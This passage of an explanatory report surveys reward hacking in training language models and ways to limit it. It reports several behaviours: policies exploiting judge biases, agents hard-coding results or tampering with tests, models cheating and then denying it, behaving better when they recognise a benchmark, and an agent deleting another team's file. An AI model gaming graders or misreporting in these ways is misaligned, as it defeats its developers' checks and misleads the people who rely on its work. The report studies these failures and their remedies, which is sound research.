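In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bias of their own in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A judge model graded each answer against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a friendly closing wish, a fixed three-part format, and praise of the answer itself, such as a remark that it meets every requirement.

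They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each bonus on two datasets, one of instructions with detailed constraints and one of health questions from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In the other two, the policy did not discover the rewarded feature before training ended. Neither dataset consists of science questions, but comparison with a control run without the bonus gives unusually clear evidence of what the bonus caused.

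| Health run | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a friendly closing wish | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

All three bonuses reduced the benefit of training, but only the self-praise bonus left the model worse than it started. So a policy can exploit its judge and still improve. A developer who only compared the trained model with the original would see a small gain in the other two runs and might miss the problem.

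The policy took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting a bonus. Wang and colleagues link this variation to how the rewarded feature was related to answer quality at the start of training. For the first 60 steps of each run, they calculated an odds ratio: the odds that a successful answer had the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the two slowest runs, both with self-praise, the ratio was between 0.5 and 0.6, so the feature was rarer among successful answers. In the three fastest, it was between 0.9 and 1.1. They suggest that training on real quality also reinforces features that tend to accompany it, so the policy produces them more often and finds the bonus sooner.

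Six runs are not many, but if the pattern holds, it matters for science. Technical terms and citations tend to accompany good answers, so if a judge overrates them, a policy would learn to exploit that bias early, while training still seems to be going well.

Once the policy discovered a bonus, it exploited it faster if the feature was easy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for all of them except the three-part format, where it succeeded 66% of the time. That format also spread much more slowly during training. Most language models can adopt a confident tone or add a reference on request, so difficulty is unlikely to slow them down in exploiting bonuses for those features.

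Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could tell from the training logs when the exploitation began, without access to the hidden bonus. Their best version detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Many of the individual answers looked harmless, and the agent could see the problem only by comparing early answers with later ones.

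### Who judged the final answers?

Other language models made all the quality measurements in these experiments, except for those in Goel and colleagues' expert study and the GPQA Diamond scores. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their panel against medical and science experts on roughly 6,400 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", with a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

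Measured against human experts, the strong verifier did as well as the panel, and the weak one scored only about five points lower. The differences look larger when measured against the panel, because each member agrees with the majority of the other members on 95% to 97% of criteria, far more often than it agrees with experts. Some of that agreement is probably shared error. The human test used different questions and answers from older models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the close match between GPT-OSS-120B and the panel during training does not rule out that the policy was exploiting mistakes that all of these models make.

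Most of the policies had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 32 billion. All are far weaker than current leading models. Mahmoud and colleagues could do only one training run for each setup, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. The rising exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appeared in both fields and at three model sizes. The 37.6% win rate in science, however, comes from a single run, as do the differences of one or two points between Chen and colleagues' rewards.

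It is also unclear which failures would carry over to rewards based on human preferences. Training with rubrics made answers almost three times as long, but in Bharadwaj and colleagues' audit, people preferred the longer version of an answer only about a third of the time, so human raters would probably have rewarded the added length less. They would have been more easily misled by a short, confident answer with a wrong conclusion, because they would have had no reference answer or list of essential facts to compare it with.

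## Do checkable answers remove the problem?

A checkable reward does not depend on headings, length or confident wording. In the simplest case it is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, which removes the most direct way for a persuasive wrong answer to earn reward. But the policy can still vary anything the checking program does not check, including the reasoning that leads to the answer.

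### Training without a reward model

*DeepSeek-R1* documents this approach in unusual detail. DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. Half of the reward was for accuracy. In maths, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the known answer. In programming, the code had to pass a set of tests. The other half was for format, which meant putting the reasoning between the right tags.

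DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining them mid-run would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers. At a dollar per answer, human judgements would have cost about 26 times as much as the computing, which DeepSeek puts at $202,000. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. With such a weak constraint, the policy would probably have over-optimised a learned reward long before the end of the run. With checkable answers, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The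 finished model also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond.

However, its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, because the reward did not penalise either problem. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for the share of words in the target language. A program can calculate that share exactly, but it does not measure correctness. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding performance.

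### The preference reward came last

R1's second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that longer training on such rewards could lead to reward hacking.

An appendix shows the helpfulness reward rising over about 700 steps while the model solved fewer problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The plotted success rates lie between 28% and 36%, so the fall was at most eight percentage points.

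DeepSeek attributes the decline to biases in the reward model, but the figure cannot confirm this. The reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions and graded only the final summary of a response. The policy may have lost some coding ability as a side effect of changing its answers to other questions, even if the reward model never scored a wrong program above a right one.

In the released model, 400 steps seem to have been few enough to avoid this.

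| Test | Marked by | Before the second stage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Judge model | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Judge model | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer key | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | Answer key | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Software tests | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The judge models rated the answers much higher after the second stage, while scores on science, maths and contest programming hardly changed. That stage also included checkable rewards for reasoning questions, which may have kept those scores from falling.

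### Right answers from wrong reasoning

If you set the escape velocity from a star equal to the speed of light, Newton's laws give a radius of r = 2GM/c². This is the correct radius for a non-rotating black hole, but the derivation is invalid. Newton's law of gravity fails in such strong fields, and the formula ½mv² for kinetic energy does not apply to light. The errors happen to cancel, so a program that checked only the final formula would give the derivation full marks.

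*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases in the output of a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. Some are numerical coincidences like this one. In others, the error does not affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but only needs the absolute value. The model may also divide by x without ruling out zero. In a "miracle step", it writes several confused lines and then states the correct result, such as x = 1003, with no justification. It could do this if it had memorised the answer.

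*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives further examples. One solution miscalculates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, but still ends with the right answer. On AIME problems, general-purpose models reached right answers by faulty reasoning significantly more often than models specialised in maths.

Such cases can be common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports on 2,000 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. Claude judged the reasoning flawed in 26% of those that reached the right answer. The figure depends on Claude's judgement and comes from an old model, and the rate in science could be quite different from the rate in maths. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. A model that knew half the answers to a four-option test and guessed the rest would score 62.5% on average,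 and a fifth of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

Training on final answers rewards a lucky derivation as much as a sound one, but sound methods should earn more over many questions. For example, the Newtonian approach to light gives only half the correct angle for starlight that bends around the Sun, so a policy that relied on it would be rewarded on the black hole question but not on the starlight one. The danger is a shortcut that works on every training question, because the reward never penalises it. Even when it earns full reward, the black hole answer would also serve a student badly if they had asked for the derivation.

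### Grading every step

A process reward model is a learned model that scores each step of a solution, so it could penalise the Newtonian derivation at the first invalid step. But DeepSeek tried this kind of grader and gave three reasons for abandoning it. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels do not scale. Third, a policy trained against a learned grader ends up exploiting it, which is the problem checkable answers were supposed to solve.

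DeepSeek still found step-by-step graders good at ranking finished solutions. *Beyond Correctness* uses one to filter the solutions that the policy learns from. Dropping the half of the solutions with correct answers that the grader rated lowest removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning.

The filter does better than chance, which would remove 50% of the flawed solutions, but not by much. If 26% of the solutions with correct answers were flawed to begin with, about 18% of the remaining ones still are. Roughly two thirds of the discarded solutions were sound.

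Filtering by final answer limits the damage a bad grader can do, because a solution with a wrong answer cannot pass even if the grader scores its steps highly. But the grader still influences which solutions with correct answers the policy imitates. If it gives higher scores to familiar-looking derivations, the policy will probably learn to write more of them, whether or not they are valid.

### Why right-or-wrong marking encourages guessing

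Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess then can't lower the score and might raise it. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of marking rewards language models for guessing rather than admitting ignorance.

GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, makes the effect easy to calculate. If 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, 11 are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a credit of +1.73, while "I don't know" gets −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. Training therefore makes "I don't know" less likely, even though most of the model's attempts at the question were wrong. If none of the 16 answers were right, they would all get the same reward and training would favour none of them, so the pressure to guess comes from questions where guesses sometimes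 succeed.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9. In the example, a penalty of 1 would change the credit for admitting ignorance from −0.58 to +0.51.

Developers have to decide how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be, because an answer key does not determine it. The size depends on how much certainty they want, since a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong melting point in a homework exercise. The policy must also be able to estimate its chance of being right. If its estimates are poor, it will still guess when it shouldn't, or give up on questions it could have answered.

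### When the check is another model

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) applies checkable rewards to a laboratory science. It introduces ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model for designing, completing, modifying and synthesising molecules. Training alternated between reinforcement learning on these rewards and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The trained model could solve chemistry problems that models without explicit reasoning often cannot.

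Chemistry also shows the limits of exact checking. A program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule to confirm that it has the requested formula, but the molecule may be too unstable to make. A new molecule has no recorded solubility to look up, so a developer who wants to reward solubility without laboratory tests needs a second model to predict it, trained on compounds that chemists have already measured.

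Such a predictor is a proxy, just as a reward model is. The main risk is again extremal Goodhart. A policy may generate molecules unlike any in the predictor's data, and the predictor's errors on those molecules could be much larger and mostly in one direction.

Simulators have the same weakness. If a simulation of a wing leaves out a source of drag, a policy can earn reward for a design that would perform badly in a wind tunnel, even though the program calculates the reward exactly as written. Chemists can test a few of the best candidates in the laboratory. This is a far better check, but it is too slow and expensive to use on millions of training answers.

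The ether0 developers also warn that the model may struggle with tasks unlike those in its training. They do not expect it to do well on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because it learned mainly from SMILES strings (a text notation for molecules) of organic compounds. They released the reward functions along with the model, so other chemists can check them for flaws.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

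Software tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write programs that passed the simplest tests but failed on harder inputs. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), AI agents sometimes cheat more directly, by writing the expected results into their code or tampering with the tests. An agent that analyses experimental data could likewise return the expected numbers instead of calculating them.

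Current models cheat even when nobody has shown them how. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who then saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat offered limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

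The experiments show that a perfectly objective check can still encourage the wrong behaviour. They measured how finished models behave when the check is revealed to them, so they do not show which part of training produced the cheating. Hidden tests make cheating harder, but they too cover only some of the possible inputs.

### Formal proof

Mathematical proofs allow the strictest check. In a language such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in code, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a model cannot earn reward by reaching a right conclusion through wrong reasoning. The check needs no answer key, so it also works for questions whose answer nobody knows. AI systems proved major mathematical results with Lean-checked proofs in 2026.

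A developer still has to close a few loopholes. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which produces only a warning, or add new axioms. If any file that compiles earned the reward, both would earn it. These loopholes are well known, and a program can detect them.

Making sure that the formal theorem means what its author intended is harder. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a careless definition can turn a deep question into a trivial one. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof.

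If the policy translates the question into Lean as well as proving it, it can gain reward by choosing a version that is easier to prove. Somebody then has to judge whether the translation is faithful, and that judgement can be wrong in the same ways as any other. People can guard against such substitutions by writing the theorem themselves and checking it carefully before training starts.

In the natural sciences, a formal proof can show only that a conclusion follows from a model of the world. For example, the estimate of the Earth's temperature wrongly applied the full intensity of sunlight to half the globe. If an author entered that absorbed energy as an assumption, Lean could verify the rest of the calculation and confirm the wrong temperature of 303 K. Checking the assumption itself requires physics and measurement. Lean also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving, so a policy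 rewarded for each new theorem could produce many that are correct but useless.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model that tries to do the task well and a model that tries to satisfy the grader will act the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

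The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
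|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run meant only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during that run. On 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed style preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks, though the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. When the documents instead described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training.

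Training a model specifically to cheat had an even clearer effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This matters for questions that no program can check. A model that optimises for the grader's approval has to find the right answer when there is a reliable answer key, but on an open research question it would write whatever the judge seemed likely to accept. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model would optimise for what looks correct when the grader is flawed. They did not test scientific explanations, and the o3 versions they studied are not the ones that OpenAI released. But their results suggest that a model could learn to optimise for the grader's approval on tasks with clear-cut rewards and keep doing so on tasks without them.

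### Do newer models cheat less?

Tests of more recent models have had mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as leaving the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the separate language model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model the testing organisation METR had evaluated.

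News reports in December 2026 were more encouraging. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks than competitors' models. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which describes the tasks as ordinary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

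| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The clearest difference is between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in at least half of their runs. The two Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fits the idea that newer models cheat less, but the models may differ in more than age. GPT-6.2 Sol also appears to cheat much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two results come from different tests.

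A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and deliberately chose a line that seemed likely to have a large effect. If the result holds more widely, a low cheating rate on a recognisable benchmark will be weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it analyses data for a scientist who is not testing it.

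## What reduces over-optimisation, and what does it cost?

Explanations, reviews and research plans have no answer key, so developers who train models on them rely on a judge for the reward and need ways to make that reward harder to exploit. Some remedies correct the reward's errors, while others only slow the policy in finding them. A KL penalty is of the second kind, and acts much like stopping training early. The difference matters in science because a policy that is only slowed still learns the judge's mistakes.

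### Averaging several reward models

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons make somewhat different errors, because details of training such as the order of the data are random. Developers can therefore train several reward models (an ensemble) and average their scores.

Suppose a right answer should get a reward of 1, and two wrong answers should get 0. One wrong answer is clumsy. The other is persuasive, and every reward model overrates it by 1.2. Each model also adds its own random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to each answer's score.

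| Reward models averaged | Clumsy wrong answer outscores the right one | Persuasive wrong answer outscores the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 56% |
| 5 | 6% | 62% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 76% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 92% |

Averaging a hundred reward models almost eliminates mistakes about the clumsy answer but makes mistakes about the persuasive one more common. A single model's random error often puts the right answer ahead of the persuasive one. Averaging cancels most of that random error, so the shared error of 1.2 determines which answer scores higher.

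Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Optimising against a large enough ensemble works as well as optimising the true reward if the reward models' errors average out to zero, but reward hacking persists if the models share errors. They also show that the loss from using a flawed reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the KL penalty's weight, β. In the example, the persuasive answer's average reward is 0.2 higher than the right answer's, which multiplies its odds against the right answer in the ideal policy by about 7 at β = 0.1 and by about 55 at β = 0.05.

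### Cautious scores

An average can also be too trusting. If five reward models score an answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3, which beats an answer that all five score 2.5. A cautious developer could use the lowest score instead, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ × variance

With λ = 0.5, the disputed answer's reward falls to 1, so the answer with the consistent scores wins.

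Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these scores in a copy of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences, and the main ensemble had five proxies with 44 million parameters each. In half the tests, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

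Best-of-n did not over-optimise against either cautious score with up to 12,500 samples, but it did over-optimise against the plain average when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. PPO still over-optimised against the cautious scores, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented this without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

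An ensemble takes a moderate amount of extra compute. A developer has to fine-tune four or five copies of a reward model and run all of them on every answer. Coste and colleagues expect little further benefit from adding more copies. The experiment simulated rater error by reversing labels at random, which is milder than a misconception that most raters share, and it did not test the latter. It also used another reward model to measure the results.

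In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on real human preferences and found errors that ensembles don't remove. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. On new answers they often disagreed, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different best answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

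Ensembles from separate pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but they cost far more because pretraining is by far the most expensive stage. Even these ensembles missed some flaws. Summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for general quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. All five members of an ensemble could give a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question.

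Combining the reward models' scores cautiously cannot identify such a reply as bad, because all the models give it a high score. The same would happen with a fluent but wrong explanation of a reaction mechanism if the preference data favoured such explanations.

### Removing known biases

A developer who knows that a reward model overrates long answers may be able to remove that bias without retraining the model. *BiasReducer* does this by editing the last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The method finds the direction in that representation that varies with a feature such as length, confidence or agreement with the user, and makes the score depend less on that direction. For a new set of questions, it selects the features to correct using only the answers and their scores, so nobody has to label which answer is better.

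The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style. On real pairs in which people had preferred a shorter, plainer answer, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is about the level of guessing.

The edits also changed what policies learned. The following results are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge.

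| Training | Quality (1 to 10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Original reward model | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Edited reward model | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |

The edited reward model also reduced verbosity and sycophancy in a second policy, based on Llama 3.2, but left quality unchanged, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

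*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* presents a similar method, CIRM, which finds individual neurons whose activity tracks one of five features (length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text) and fixes each neuron at its median value. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

In one example, two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. The short one correctly says that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The longer one uses bold text and attributes the red colour to an invented "autumn hormone". The original reward model scored the longer answer slightly higher (−3.03 against −3.05), while CIRM scored the short one higher (−3.06 against −3.13).

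Such reversals were too rare to change the totals much. On the hard split of RM-Bench, CIRM raised one reward model's score from 45.7% to 47.6% and lowered another's from 49.8% to 49.0%. An older length correction raised the second model's hard score to 80.1% but lowered its easy score from 88.4% to 59.6%. That correction had largely replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones.

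CIRM's evaluation also includes TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has known answers, which is rare among tests in this field. In four comparisons, policies trained on preferences from the edited reward models scored between 0.3 points lower and 1.0 points higher than those trained on preferences from the originals. So there is little sign that removing these style biases made the policies more truthful.

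Both methods require few resources, but someone has to list the biases in advance. Neither method would find a false belief about chemistry, because it is not a feature like length or bold text.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Fresh human comparisons keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, but people have to make them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old comparisons instead. The method pauses policy training, retrains the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy is likely to write, and then resumes.

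The weight of a pair is

w = [π_now(chosen) × π_now(rejected)] / [π_start(chosen) × π_start(rejected)]

where π_now and π_start are an answer's probabilities under the current and starting policies. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. With enough data, this gives the reward model that best fits the raters' choices among the current policy's answers.

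Long answers make the raw weights vary enormously, so a few pairs could dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which reduces even a weight of e^100 to about 1.1. Their correction is therefore much weaker than the theory calls for.

They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from the original one, because the retrained reward model should be reliable near the latest policy. To separate the effects, they trained a 1-billion-parameter summariser in several ways and recorded how often a gold reward model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries.

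| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one reweighted reward model | 68.6% |
| Full method, two reweighted reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point of the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, without any change to the reward model. This estimate comes from single runs, so the remaining third is uncertain. The whole method does seem to work, raising the average win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a chatbot task, the gain was only three or four points.

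Reweighting needs no new labels, but the developer must retrain the reward model at each stage and know how probable each labelled answer was under the starting policy. None of the tests measured correctness. If raters preferred a wrong explanation, reweighting makes the reward model fit that preference more closely when the policy starts to write similar explanations.

### Rewriting the rubric

Developers can also update a rubric as the policy changes, which the Dr Tulu and online rubric elicitation projects did in 2025. The rubric on catalysis did not penalise the false claim that catalysts only work at high temperatures. If the policy began to make this claim, for example, a person or model reading its latest answers could add a criterion against it.

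Unlike reweighting old labels, rewriting the rubric can cover errors that nobody anticipated. But whoever rewrites it has to recognise the error. A model that shares the policy's misconception might add a criterion that rewards the error. Frequent rewriting also requires many more calls to a capable model, and it makes progress harder to follow, because a reward of 0.8 may not mean the same thing under two versions of the rubric.

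### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step. The same criterion, such as "well-organized", appears in many rubrics, so a policy can keep earning credit by opening every answer with a tidy list. If the criterion counts only some of the time, the list earns credit less reliably.

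All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same selection of criteria, which keeps the comparison fair, and the selection changes at the next step. Suppose one answer scores 4 points higher than its rivals on a single criterion, while another scores 1 point higher on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. But the first loses its whole lead half the time, and the second only one time in 16. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a proven mechanism.

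The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on science and medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the training answers. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a gold score on questions from other benchmarks, ResearchQA for science and HealthBench-Hard for medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter science model's gold score peaked near step 200 and then fell by about 22 points, to roughly 46% at step 600. Its average reward on the training questions over the last 200 steps was 94.8%. The medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell more slowly, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%.

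The table gives each run's best gold score and its average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model | Criteria dropped | Science, best | Science, late | Medicine, best | Medicine, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| 8B | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| 8B | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 4B | none | 63.2 | 41.6 | 27.9 | 23.2 |
| 4B | about 30% | 62.6 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 23.9 |
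| 4B | about 50% | 63.4 | 43.7 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B | none | 50.3 | 34.4 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | about 30% | 53.6 | 36.8 | 20.1 | 18.0 |
| 1.7B | about 50% | 52.3 | 37.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 |

Dropping half the criteria (dropout) raised the largest science model's gold score late in training by 7 points, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have given a gold score of 67.5, about 10 points higher than the late score with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who don't know when to stop, which is usually the case without a gold score.

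The benefit of dropout persisted when Yang and colleagues extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two passes through the data. It was largest on criteria about substance. At step 600, the science model trained with half the criteria met 55.9% of those requiring a comparison, while the model trained without dropout met 41.9%. Both models met only 0.5% of the criteria about citations.

The gains in medicine are less certain. Yang and colleagues twice ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout, and the late scores were 26.2 and 23.1. Most of the medical improvements in the table are smaller than this 3.1-point difference, and nearly all come from single runs. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

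Dropping more criteria is not always better. When 60% were dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's late score was slightly below the untreated run's, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did slightly worse than no treatment.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is independently dropped with a 50% chance, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block. In their main comparisons, this added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late gold score, but for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which method scores higher depends on which of the repeated runs one compares.

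Rubric Dropout adds almost no work, since it changes one line of the reward calculation and requires no extra grading. However, the gold score comes from another model grading against a rubric, so it doesn't measure how many of the science answers were true. The collapse was also easy to see, because late in the science run without dropout, every answer hit the length limit and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout may be less effective against a policy that still writes readable explanations but includes a false step.

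### Better-informed judgements

The remaining option is to improve the judgements. By the earlier estimate from GPQA, non-experts would pick the right answer out of two about 56% of the time and experts about 77%. If non-experts' errors were independent, a majority vote of five would be right 61% of the time, and it would take about 37 of them to match one expert.

More time and access to sources can partly replace expertise. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators check each sentence of answers to questions from a Chinese search engine. One annotator marked whether the sentence agreed with the documents supplied with the question. Another then used web searches, reference works and specialist databases to judge whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason for the judgement.

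The two steps are separate because a source can mislead a judge. In one example, the question is when George Orwell wrote *1984*, and the document gives the novel's publication year, 1949. Ma and colleagues mark the answer 1949 as wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948, but a rater who only compared the answer with the document would probably approve it.

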